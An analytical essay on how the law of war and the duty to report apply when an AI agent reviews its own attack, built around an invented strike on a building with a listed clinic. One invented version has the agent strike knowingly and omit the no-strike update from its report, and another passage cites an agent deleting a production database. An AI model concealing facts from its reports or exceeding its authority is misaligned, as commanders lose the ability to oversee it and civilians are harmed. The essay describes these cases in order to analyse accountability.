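# Can an AI Agent Recognize Its Own Action as a Possible Law-of-War Violation?

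## The duty to report and the need to recognize what happened

Armed forces that accept legal limits on how they fight usually also require their members to report possible violations. In the United States, commanders must report alleged or suspected violations of the law of war under a Department of Defense directive, according to a short overview by Ney (2020), then the department's General Counsel. The directive applies this duty to "reportable incidents", which must go up the chain of command. An event becomes reportable once a unit commander or other responsible official determines, from credible information, that it potentially involves a war crime or other violation, even if it later proves not to.

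The word "determines" matters because somebody has to look at a casualty count, or at a few minutes of drone video, and see that the rule might apply. If nobody does, the incident goes unreported. This can happen without bad faith. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that US Africa Command's reporting policy used outdated definitions of "reportable incident", and warned that the command might therefore not be aware of every allegation. Officers there could have followed the policy exactly and still missed cases.

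The difficulty grows when an AI system plans or carries out the attack. The system may have most of the information about the event before any human does, so what a commander can determine depends on which information the system passes on. In selecting that information, the system judges its own conduct. Whether it can do so reliably is partly a legal question, because the law defines what the system has to recognize, and partly a question for experiments on AI models.

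### Terms

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, lists some civilian uses, such as scheduling meetings, making purchases and booking tickets. A military agent's tools can include weapons, sensors and networks. Each step shapes the next, so an early mistake, such as mislabeling a building, can affect every later step.

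The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Lewis and Sweeney (2025) point out in *Exercising Cognitive Agency* that no rule of international law deals expressly with AI in war, so states have to work out how the existing rules apply to it.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose this protection while doing so. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack applies before and during the attack. It requires doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing means and timing that keep civilian harm low, and calling the attack off if the target turns out to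 be protected.

A no-strike list is a military's register of places, such as hospitals and schools, that its forces may not attack without special review. The list is an administrative tool for applying the law, so a clinic has legal protection whether or not it is listed. An attack on a listed place is a strong sign of a violation, but not proof.

Violations of these rules leave different amounts of evidence. A strike on a school causes damage that journalists, aid workers or satellite images may reveal. A failure to verify a target may leave no evidence outside the attacker's own records. An agent that skipped a feasible check and happened to hit a real weapons store has arguably broken the rule on precautions, yet video of the strike would look like a success. The agent and its logs may be the only sources of evidence for such a breach.

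### Three questions about the same event

A strike that goes wrong raises three questions: whether the attacker broke the law of war, whether anyone committed a war crime, and whether someone must report the event. People tend to treat these as one question, but the answers can differ, and an agent or a commander who confuses them will report too little.

In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) treat war crimes as a subset of law-of-war violations. A state is responsible for a breach of any rule that binds it, if the act or omission is attributable to that state. War crimes are the serious violations, and a person can be convicted of one only if they had a guilty state of mind. Their two examples for autonomous weapons are someone who uses the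 weapon intending to attack protected people or objects, and someone who uses it knowing that it will cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.

Much unlawful conduct is therefore not a war crime. Bo and colleagues note that failing to take precautions in attack is not in itself a crime under international law. Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness about an attack's effects is enough for criminal responsibility. When an autonomous weapon behaves unpredictably and kills people nobody meant to harm, investigators may even struggle to tell whether the state broke a rule or the deaths were an accident that broke none.

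The duty to report applies when there is credible information of a possible violation, which is a lower standard than proof that one occurred. Someone has to decide whether to report within hours or days, before any inquiry has established what happened. Reporting can be the right decision even if the inquiry later finds no breach. A commander who treats a report as a confession will be tempted to wait for proof, which the rule does not require.

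A strike on a clinic can violate the law of war without being a crime, and it can be reportable even if it is neither a violation nor a crime. An agent may be right that it did not intend to hit a clinic, and that under criminal law there was therefore no war crime, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that there is nothing to report.

### AI agents in targeting and cyber operations in 2026

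AI is already part of routine US targeting work, mostly in a supporting role. In September, Harper (2026) reported on the spread of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for this purpose, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps. Maven gathers data from many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024), and computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. A human user can then select a marked target, see which strike assets are nearby and compare them by measures such as time to strike. The vision models only label what they detect, so they are not agents in the sense used here.

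The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, added AI agents in June 2026 when it launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department also says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

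That assurance covers who decides, but not what that person gets to see. If an agent scans thousands of items and presents three options, a commander can weigh those three but usually won't know what the agent passed over, which could include a notice about a clinic. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, on an agent at a private firm that wiped a live production database. The article adds that agents cannot tell when they are going wrong unless someone has implemented them carefully. A defense intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

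Cyber operations are moving faster toward agents that act. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that US Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. In April 2026, the Army's own cyber command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for particular jobs, including network analyst and data engineer. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the task force trains the agents, runs them in a sealed test environment, and then gradually lets them into the Army's part of the military network while human operators check their work and retrain them. The task force has also "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents.

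Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, told the same conference audience that none of its agents "have strayed to this point". How reliable that statement is depends on how well the agents are checked. For now, humans check narrow tasks one at a time, which makes errors easier to catch. Eubank also said that the command plans to loosen the limits on the agents step by step as they learn. Checking their work this closely will become harder as that happens.

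Offensive agents are at an earlier stage. Documents that Biddle obtained describe an Army program, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would move through an adversary's computer systems on their own, "identifying and neutralizing" targets. According to a question-and-answer document for potential contractors, neutralizing a threat could mean disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The program is in development, and the documents do not show that the Army has used such an agent against anyone. If it does use one, the rule of distinction will be hard to apply, because states disagree about which cyber operations legally count as "attacks," and a hospital may share a network with a legitimate target.

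### Humans still hold the duty

None of this has changed the formal duty to report. In August 2026 the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the law of war directive dated July 2, 2020, with no later change. The directive on autonomy in weapon systems had not changed since January 2023. A June 2026 memorandum from the department, *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), cites the 2020 directive as policy in force. A commander or another responsible official must therefore still make the determination.

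The United Nations group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons has agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Lewis and Sweeney go further, arguing that only humans can carry out a state's obligations under the law of war, and that those humans must exercise what they call cognitive agency, a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind" directed at the tasks the obligation involves. On this view, a commander could not meet an obligation simply by letting a machine's verdict stand.

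Lewis and Sweeney, however, present their premises as arguable readings of existing law, and they work through only proportionality and the detention of civilians in detail, so the case for reporting would need its own argument. They also leave open how far the responsible humans may rely on AI while exercising that agency, which matters more in practice. A commander who conscientiously considers an agent's summary of each strike and reports whatever looks suspicious may well be doing everything the law requires, but the quality of those reports will still depend on whether the agent included the suspicious facts. Commanders have other sources, including their own sensors, complaints from the people attacked and the press, but information from these often arrives late, and for a cyber operation inside a closed network it may not arrive at all.

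### An invented strike

The following case is invented. It recurs from here on, always with the same facts.

At 14:10 an AI agent attacks a building that it rates 85% likely to hold a drone workshop. It expects the attack to kill two civilians. Nine people die. An update sent at 11:30 that day had put a clinic on the ground floor of the building on the no-strike list. The case has three versions, which differ only in what became of that update:

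- In version A the update never arrived.
- In version B the agent saw the update waiting, noted that it might concern this building, and did not open it.
- In version C the agent read the update, struck the building anyway, and left the update out of its report.

The invented agent carries out the attack itself, which is more authority than the Pentagon says Agent Network has. It is closer to what the Army plans for computer networks, according to its documents, but the example uses a physical target, where the consequences are easier to picture. Words such as "saw" and "noted" refer to what is in the agent's records and imply nothing about whether it is conscious. In version B, for instance, the agent logged that the update might concern the target.

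The numbers are open to interpretation. The 85% rating means the agent estimated about a one-in-seven chance that the building held no workshop. The attack killed nine people rather than the expected two, which might be due to a careless forecast or bad luck. The update went out two hours and forty minutes before the attack, which should have been enough time for a working system to deliver it and a careful one to read it.

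A video of the strike would show the same building hit at the same minute and the same people killed in all three versions. The law treats the versions very differently, roughly as honest error, willful blindness and deliberate concealment, and only the agent's records and reasoning distinguish them. What the agent could recognize also differs. In version A, it could not have known about the clinic when it fired, however good its judgment, and the first person able to connect the strike with the list would be someone else who held the update. In version B, the agent had a reason to suspect and an easy way to find out. In version C, it had the decisive fact, and a commander who relied on its report would have had no reason to think there was anything to determine.

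## Judging a strike by what was known at the time

The law judges an attacker by what the attacker knew, or could reasonably have known, when it decided to attack, not by what a video of the strike shows. Lawyers call this the Rendulic standard, or Rendulic rule, after a German general whose army devastated northern Norway to slow an invasion that never came. An AI agent that reviews its own strike has to apply the rule to itself, and the judges in the 1948 case left some of the details it needs vague.

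### Finnmark, 1944

In June 1944 Lothar Rendulic took command of the German 20th Mountain Army, which held the far north of Finland. Finland, until then Germany's ally, made peace with the Soviet Union in September and gave the German troops fourteen days to leave, which was impossible. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometers of bad roads. In mid-October Germany recalled his four best mountain divisions, roughly half the army's strength. At the end of that month, on Hitler's order, his troops drove out the people of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, and destroyed the houses, bridges, ports and communication lines. Soviet soldiers had already crossed into Norway and reached the town of Kirkenes, but they stopped near the Tana River and took up defensive positions.

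A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic with other generals in what became known as the Hostage case. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently required it, and the prosecution argued that Rendulic had destroyed property without such a need. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges granted that, in retrospect, the facts could well support the prosecution, but held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

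The judges then reviewed what Rendulic knew and did not know. He knew that the Russians had excellent troops behind him, two or three land routes, and ships that could land forces in his rear. He knew little about their intentions, and extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) quotes his testimony that his nearest airbase was about 1,000 kilometers from the Murmansk railway, whose traffic he wanted to watch. The tribunal decided that he could "honestly conclude" that urgent necessity justified the destruction. It held that he had committed no crime even if he had judged wrongly, and in 1948 it acquitted him on that charge but convicted him on others.

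The judges who excused Rendulic for what he could not see were much harder on commanders who had information and did not use it. Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the Balkans, had received reports of the unlawful killing of thousands of people in reprisals. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the judges ruled that a general cannot defend himself by showing that he never read such reports, since his subordinates sent them for his benefit. If a report was plainly inadequate, he had to demand a better one. List's case concerned crimes by other people over many months, so it applies to an AI agent's unread messages only by analogy.

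Historians have since weakened the factual basis of the acquittal. Nobuo Hayashi summarizes their work in *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), published by West Point's Lieber Institute. Rendulic and his senior officers apparently thought some destruction necessary but saw total devastation as a distraction from the retreat. The idea of destroying everything came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi governor of Norway, who had political reasons for emptying the region before the exiled Norwegian government could return. The prosecutors never asked why Rendulic had not adjusted the destruction to the threat in each place, and the judges largely took his account at face value. Hayashi thinks Rendulic most likely used military necessity to rationalize Terboven's project after the fact.

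If that is right, the leading case on honest mistakes may not have involved an honest mistake. This matters for any decision-maker that reviews its own conduct, because the rule depends on establishing what the decision-maker believed at the time, and the decision-maker has the strongest reason to remember that belief favorably.

### How the rule entered modern law

States brought the Rendulic rule into Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out distinction, proportionality and precautions in detail, through declarations. The treaty has no article by that name. At least thirteen states declared how they understood a commander's duty to decide on limited information, and many of the texts appear in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Verdragen van Genève van 12 augustus 1949*. Canada declared that commanders decide on information "reasonably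 available to them at the relevant time" and that nobody may judge them on what came to light later, and Germany explicitly excluded hindsight.

The wording varies in ways that could decide a case. Belgium's declaration covers relevant information that was available and that it was "feasible for him to obtain", so an attacker can't plead ignorance of something they could easily have asked about. Austria referred to information "actually available", which a lenient reader could limit to what had reached the commander. A delivered but unopened message clearly counts under Belgium's wording. It probably counts under Austria's too, though a defense lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

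The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) turned this idea into a test in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Prosecutors charged Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, with a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges imagined a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position and asked whether that person, using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They applied a similar standard to mistaken identity, under which nobody may attack a person when it is unreasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant.

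The test compares the attacker with an imagined person in the same circumstances who makes reasonable use of the information available. A court therefore cannot treat the attacker as having seen a photograph that someone developed the next day, but the attacker also cannot benefit from having read the available information carelessly. This makes the rule less forgiving than the ban on hindsight alone would suggest.

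Piątkowski's account of the German air raid on the Polish town of Wieluń on September 1, 1939 illustrates the second half. Some historians explain the raid as an intelligence error. According to Piątkowski, the Germans sent two reconnaissance aircraft ahead of the bombers, but the crews could not find the town in the morning fog, and the bombers took off anyway. Piątkowski thinks the commander, Wolfram von Richthofen, fell below the standard of a reasonable commander because he let the attack go ahead without the results of the reconnaissance his own side had ordered.

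The United States never joined the protocol, but its Law of War Manual contains a version of the rule, which the Pentagon rewrote in July 2023. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) describes the new text, which requires decision-makers to determine in good faith, on the available information, that a target is a military objective. Good faith means an honest and genuine belief. There is no fixed standard of proof, and some doubt does not rule out an attack, but speculation cannot justify one. Decision-makers must also start by presuming that a person or object is protected. In the older text, which Lawfare printed beside the new one, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any such presumption.

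This part of the manual still omits "reasonably" before "available". The Lieber Institute commentary notes the omission and distinguishes considering information from relying on it. It argues that international law requires an attacker to consider all relevant and reasonably available information, but then lets the attacker rely on whatever seems most trustworthy. An agent that read a report and set it aside as unreliable has considered it, perhaps badly, while an agent that never opened it has not.

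### Honest belief or reasonable belief

The Nuremberg tribunal used the word "honestly" in the decisive sentence of its judgment. Hayashi's Lieber Institute article quotes that sentence twice, once correctly and once with "reasonably" by mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the judgment also required facts that would justify the action after someone had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". The judges never explained how they would have judged a general whose belief was sincere but unreasonable.

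According to Hayashi, the contributors to the book he summarizes conclude that current law requires an attacker's error to be both honest and reasonable, and that an error caused by failing to check the available information is neither. There is a serious case for requiring only honesty. Commanders act quickly, in fear and on poor information, while judges review their decisions in safety. Criminal punishment is also a harsh response to bad judgment, and English law has at times accepted an honest mistake of fact as a defense even when it was unreasonable. But these arguments are mostly about when to punish a person, and they are weaker when the question is whether the attack broke a rule. The duty to verify a target would mean little if attackers could escape it by honestly believing, without checking, that the target was lawful.

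The reasonableness standard doesn't specify how much information is enough. Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, draws on US law on police searches, where an officer needs fairly little information to pat down a suspect for weapons and far more to search a home. Corn proposes the same sliding scale for attacks, so the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more information the attacker needs before the belief is reasonable. He warns against applying police rules to war wholesale, and his scale doesn't give percentages, but it suggests that an 85% estimate could be enough for an isolated shed and too little for a building full of people.

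If the only test is whether an AI agent honestly held its estimate, an agent that logged "85% workshop" before the attack passes, even if it reached that figure by ignoring half its evidence. Such a test would clear almost every agent that did not lie. A reasonableness test is harder to apply, but it at least lets a reviewer compare the agent's conduct with something other than the agent's own account.

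### Kabul, August 29, 2021

Humans have trouble with this too. Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone crew fired on a car that American forces had followed for hours. The strike cell had told the officer with authority over the attack that it was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military defended the strike for nearly three weeks before admitting the mistake.

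Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the team had misinterpreted its intelligence in real time, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. He also told reporters that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for one.

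The ban on hindsight accounts for part of this outcome. Nobody in the strike cell knew where the driver worked, and everyone feared a second bombing. Confirmation bias, however, concerns how the team used information it already had. If the law requires reasonable use of information, a finding that the team read the evidence with bias but broke no law needs explaining. Two possible explanations would lead to very different rules for the next case. One is that any reasonable team under that pressure would have read the evidence the same way, and the other is that an honest belief was enough.

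The manual treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training and red-teaming (assigning people to attack the team's own conclusion), as extra precautions that the law does not require. The Lieber Institute commentary makes the related objection that if a military knows the bias leads to wrong targets and knows what reduces it, then feasible precautions must include the remedy. That is persuasive, at least when the attacker has hours to prepare. Hayashi's Lieber Institute article reports a broader criticism by the philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, who argue that the phrase "tragic mistakes" encourages people to see civilian deaths from drone strikes as inevitable and blameless.

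The hardest part of the case is the child, who appeared on the video before the launch. That information was available, but it isn't clear that a reasonable crew would have noticed it, and anyone who watches the recording now knows what to look for. Missing the child would be harder to excuse if software had been examining every frame.

### Rebuilding the moment of decision

The Nuremberg judges never set out what Rendulic knew or could have known at each place and date. An agent reviewing the invented strike, or a human reviewing it later, has to set out what was known or could have been known at 14:10.

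The judgment is based on a dated record of the information the agent had or could have looked up. The record includes the messages that had reached the agent, opened or not, and the sensor frames that had arrived, processed or not. It also includes the contents, at that hour, of the registers and databases the agent could have queried, and the agent's estimates as they stood when it relied on them. If the agent could still have diverted the weapon after 14:10, the record has to continue past that time, because the duty to call off an attack lasts as long as calling it off is possible.

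US intelligence standards separate how likely something is from how much confidence an analyst has in the assessment, and an agent's record should do the same. An 85% rating based on a week of clear video warrants more confidence than an 85% rating based on one old tip. The agent must also keep the original number, because if it recalculates after learning about the clinic, hindsight will probably lower the result. If it records only "high confidence", reviewers can't see that it had estimated about a one-in-seven chance of error.

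It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of a language model's judgment of an attack, because its answer can depend on anything in its context, meaning all the text and other data before it when it answers, including its own earlier reasoning and actions. Telling the model to ignore the nine deaths doesn't remove them from the context. A cleaner method is to give a fresh copy of the model only the material from before the attack and ask what it would check and whether it would fire. But this method risks leaving out too much, because a person or program has to decide what counts as material from before the attack. If only what the agent had read is included, the unopened update is omitted and version B becomes version A.

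Hindsight can also help the attacker. If the building had turned out to hold only drones, the agent in version B might treat the unopened update as harmless, although skipping it was just as risky a decision at 14:10. In a Lieber Institute article, Hayashi asks a similar question about Finnmark: if the Soviets had come and the devastation had slowed them, would anyone have complained that Rendulic ordered it for the wrong reason? For precautions, a good result should not excuse the decision, because a rule that excludes unlucky outcomes must also exclude lucky ones.

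All this assumes that the record still exists. An agent that works for many hours produces more text than a model can take in at once, so developers often have the agent summarize older material and continue from the summary. Raw sensor data takes up storage, so a system may overwrite it within hours. Each step discards details that looked unimportant at the time. A line such as "one update waiting, may concern this building" could easily shrink to "no-strike list checked this morning". The agent would later read its own summary, find no sign of an unread message and conclude in good faith that none had existed.

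A summary written after the attack can also mix what the agent learned at 15:00 with what it had at 14:10, leaving no way to separate them. If the original material is gone, nobody can tell what was available at the time. The agent should say so in its review, because missing evidence of an update is weak evidence that there was no update. The risk of losing this material is also a reason to preserve logs outside the agent's own memory.

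### What is reasonably available to a machine

Rendulic could not send aircraft through the polar night, but an agent with a working connection can query a no-strike register in seconds. Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, so the law requires more checking as checking gets easier. An article on automation in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series observes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed along with new ways of gathering and combining data. Corn's scale supports the same conclusion, because skipping a two-second check is hard to call reasonable when an error could kill people.

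An agent that can search quickly may still be unable to get the information it needs. It may lack permission to open a classified database, or the enemy may be jamming its link. Retrieving ten thousand documents is also quicker than working out which one matters. And sometimes no database has the right answer. In May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because planners believed the building was a Yugoslav procurement office. None of the databases they used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location, so searching them faster would not have revealed the mistake.

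It also matters who had the information. After a 2019 air strike at Baghuz in Syria, for which estimates of civilian deaths range from four to 64, the Army general who reviewed it concluded that the ground commander had relied on inaccurate data through no fault of his own. The general had seen information that the commander lacked at the time. That reasoning is fair to an officer on the ground but less convincing for a network of agents, in which one program may hold the warning while another fires. If each agent were judged only by the information in its own context, a military could reduce the information that counts against it by dividing the work among more agents. A better rule would count any information that the connected system held and could have delivered to the firing agent in time.

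Some limits on what an agent could know will result from people's decisions. If an engineer gave the agent no access to the register, the agent could not have checked it, and the failure lies with whoever fielded the agent in that condition. The Lieber Institute commentary on automated responses similarly, though provisionally, places the duty of good faith on the people who procure, test, install, activate, monitor and command such systems. An agent's review should therefore record that it had no access, because otherwise nobody will look for the person who made that choice.

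Existing law would compare the agent with a "reasonable commander", but that standard is unclear even for humans. Hayashi's Lieber Institute article cites the lawyer Valentin Jeutner, who asks whether it means an ordinary person or a military one. No commander could read four hundred messages in an hour, so a purely human standard would excuse an agent that missed one of them, even though the agent could have read them all.

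Comparing the agent with a reasonable system has the opposite problem, because it would make common failures lawful just for being common. If every current vision model mistakes a certain kind of ambulance for a truck, a reasonable system makes that mistake too, and the error counts as reasonable even where a human would have recognized the ambulance at once.

The Galić test suggests a way to combine the two. It uses an imagined person in the actual perpetrator's circumstances, and an agent's circumstances include its speed and access to data. Under Algeria's declaration on the protocol, the means available at the time likewise help determine how to judge a decision. So an agent could be compared with a careful commander who had the same tools. That commander would have used the fast search and known not to trust the vision model on ambulances. No court has settled this for AI agents, and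 Hayashi lists what counts as available to a decision-maker, "human or otherwise", as an open question.

### Versions A and B

In version A, the update about the clinic never arrived. A reviewer therefore has to set aside the clinic and the nine deaths, and judge the strike on the 85% rating and the forecast of two civilian deaths. Version A also assumes that the agent could not have found out about the clinic. In a real case someone would have to establish that, because a log of incoming messages looks the same whether the register was unavailable or the agent never asked for it. If the register was unavailable, the agent is in roughly the position that the Nuremberg judges attributed to Rendulic, and attacking the clinic was a mistake but not a violation. The reviewer still has to examine the rating and the forecast, since the agent may have reached either one carelessly.

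The ban on hindsight applies to judging the strike, but people can still use later information to notice that the strike needs judging. When the agent or its commander learns in the evening that the building held a clinic, that fact is very useful for deciding whether to investigate, even though it cannot help decide whether the agent acted reasonably at 14:10.

The second half of the rule matters most in version B, where the update was waiting and the agent had noted that it might concern this building. Opening the message was feasible and would have taken almost no time. A crowded queue is a weak excuse, because the agent had already singled out this message. The building was not going to move, so the agent could have waited. The tribunal's ruling on List's unread reports counts against the agent, as does the criticism of von Richthofen, who attacked without the result of his own reconnaissance.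 A careful commander with the same tools would have read the update and held fire at least until someone had established whether the clinic was still there.

The agent in version B could truthfully report that it did not know about the clinic when it fired. That might clear it under a test of honesty alone, but not under the fuller test, because the reconstruction of 14:10 should include the contents of the update even though the agent had not read them. If the agent opens the message at 14:30 and classes its contents as later knowledge to avoid hindsight, it will exclude information that it had before it fired.

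## Recognizing an attack on a protected person or place

Once a reviewer has a dated record of the information the agent had at 14:10, they can compare it with the rule of distinction, which Additional Protocol I sets out in Articles 48 and 50 to 52. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian.

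### Aim, impact and status

An agent reviewing its own strike can apply the rule by checking, in order, what it aimed at, what it hit, what legal status that person or object had, and how much doubt about that status remained.

"What it aimed at" can mean a point on the ground or whatever the agent believed was there. If the agent in the invented strike logs its aim as "drone workshop", it has already decided the building's status, whereas the building's coordinates and outline are measurements that somebody can check. A review should therefore start from the coordinates.

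Comparing the aim point with the impact point distinguishes a miss from a misidentified target, two accidents that can cause similar damage. If a bomb meant for a workshop drifts onto the clinic next door, the attacker missed, and the open questions concern precautions and proportionality. The attacker misidentified the target if the bomb hits its aim point and the building turns out to be a clinic.

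Lawyers disagree about whether an honest misidentification breaks the rule of distinction. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that it is hard to hold a state responsible for mistaken attacks on civilians by forces using AI because existing law is unclear about mistakes, and that AI adds little to the difficulty. A reporter doesn't have to settle the question, because the US directive covers potential violations.

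Protected status is harder to determine for people than for buildings. Article 50 defines civilians as roughly everyone who does not belong to the armed forces. A crowd of civilians stays protected even if a few fighters are in it. Article 51 bans attacks that have no specific military objective, so an agent that fired into a district without a particular target can't clear itself on the grounds that it never aimed at civilians.

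### Resolving doubt

Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects. It covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker in doubt must presume that they are not in military use.

Read literally, these rules would forbid most attacks, since attackers are rarely certain. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule for persons applies only to "substantial doubt still remaining" after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. Under the US manual, as rewritten in 2023, attackers must also presume protection but may attack despite some doubt. The treaty rule and the manual probably give the same answer in most cases.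 But if good information points to military use of a house and real doubt remains, a strict reading of Article 52 would forbid the attack, while the manual might permit it.

Whatever level of doubt the law allows, the agent's 85% is only its estimate that the building held a workshop. A building can have a workshop upstairs and a clinic on the ground floor, so the remaining 15% is not the probability of a clinic. The agent needed a separate estimate of whether anyone protected was using the building. If it took its high workshop estimate as evidence that no clinic was there, it made a reasoning error that a reviewer can find in the log without knowing any law.

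### How a no-strike list works

Crews can't apply a treaty article by article to every building, so armed forces determine the status of many sites in advance and record it in a list. The 2015 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, since replaced, set out the American procedure. Each regional command kept a list for its area. Each entry had at least an identification number, a category code, a name, a coordinate and a note on how it was derived. Entries for facilities were also supposed to include an outline with corner points, which automated tools could compare with a planned strike.

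Category I codes covered the most sensitive sites, including hospitals and clinics, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. Category II codes covered ordinary civilian objects, such as housing, markets, power lines and food stores. To start a list, an analyst queried the intelligence database for a core set of codes, drawn mostly from Category I. The core set left out apartment blocks and markets, though commands could add them. Even a Category I site might be missing if the command considered it dual-use. An agent that finds no entry for a building has therefore learned little about whether civilians are inside.

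Commands also kept a restricted target list of lawful targets that they had limited for other reasons, for example because they would lose intelligence by destroying a site. Hitting one without permission breaks an order but usually not the law of war. Mistaking a restricted target for a protected one is less dangerous than the reverse, because an agent that classifies a hospital as "restricted" may conclude that it needs only a senior officer's approval to attack it.

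The lists changed constantly. A command could add an at-risk site before verifying it. It had to send changes down to every level, using email or web postings for units not connected to the database, and check each target against the latest list before an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's planning guide *Decision-Making Process in Military Combat Operations* (2013) likewise recommends that staff continuously update the locations of protected people and sites and share them promptly with the targeting team.

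If the enemy stored weapons in a school, the school could lose its protection. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative could take it off the list, with a record of the date, time and reason. Analysts kept the civilian code and added a "hostile" one, so a search could return both. As exceptions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed forces to attack a site that was still listed if intelligence confirmed its military use and the strike was urgent, or if troops were taking fire from it. An agent that struck a listed site may therefore have acted lawfully, but somebody should be able to produce the removal record or the intelligence behind the exception.

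### What a machine can check exactly

Software can compute in milliseconds whether an impact point lies inside the outline of a listed site, but it has to allow for measurement error. Suppose the impact location is accurate to 5 meters and a listed clinic's outline to 10. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 11 meters (the square root of 5² + 10²), so an impact 8 meters outside the outline should still count as a possible hit. Errors in a site's entry in the list are worse. The Joint Chiefs had analysts look for sites with several identification numbers, names that did not match their numbers, and inaccurate coordinates for city centers.

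The agent should search by location and collect every match. Under the American procedure, a protected site inside a military target's boundaries went on the no-strike list and the target went on the target list, but the two could share an identification number. A search by number for the building in the invented strike might therefore return only the workshop.

Software can also check which version of the list the agent had loaded, without anyone having to interpret the agent's reasoning. In version B, comparing the loaded list with the newest one in the queue would have shown at 14:10 that the agent's copy was out of date. In version A, the same comparison finds nothing because the update never arrived. "Not on the list" would be true of the old list, and the most the agent can do is record that list's date and the time of its last contact with the source.

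### What needs judgment

Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and no register can show whether someone is doing so. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch, and the two look the same on camera. A civilian who planted a bomb on Monday may also have regained protection by Wednesday, and states disagree about how to treat people who take part repeatedly.

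Surrender raises a similar problem. Article 41 of the protocol protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if the attacker recognizes this or should recognize it in the circumstances. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at an American drone, and US forces took them prisoner. In 2007, according to a military log that WikiLeaks published, a US helicopter crew in Iraq reported two men trying to surrender, a military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Trained people can disagree about what counts as surrender, so an agent's confidence that nobody surrendered is weak evidence, particularly if its vision model has no category for the gesture.

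"Dual-use" buildings serve both military and civilian purposes, such as a power station that supplies a barracks and a maternity ward. Under the law, a building is a military objective if it meets the two conditions in Article 52, and civilian if it does not. The Joint Chiefs left it to commanders to determine a site's predominant function from current intelligence, and civilians inside a dual-use building still counted as civilians in the casualty estimate. An attack on a building that qualifies as a military objective can therefore still be disproportionate.

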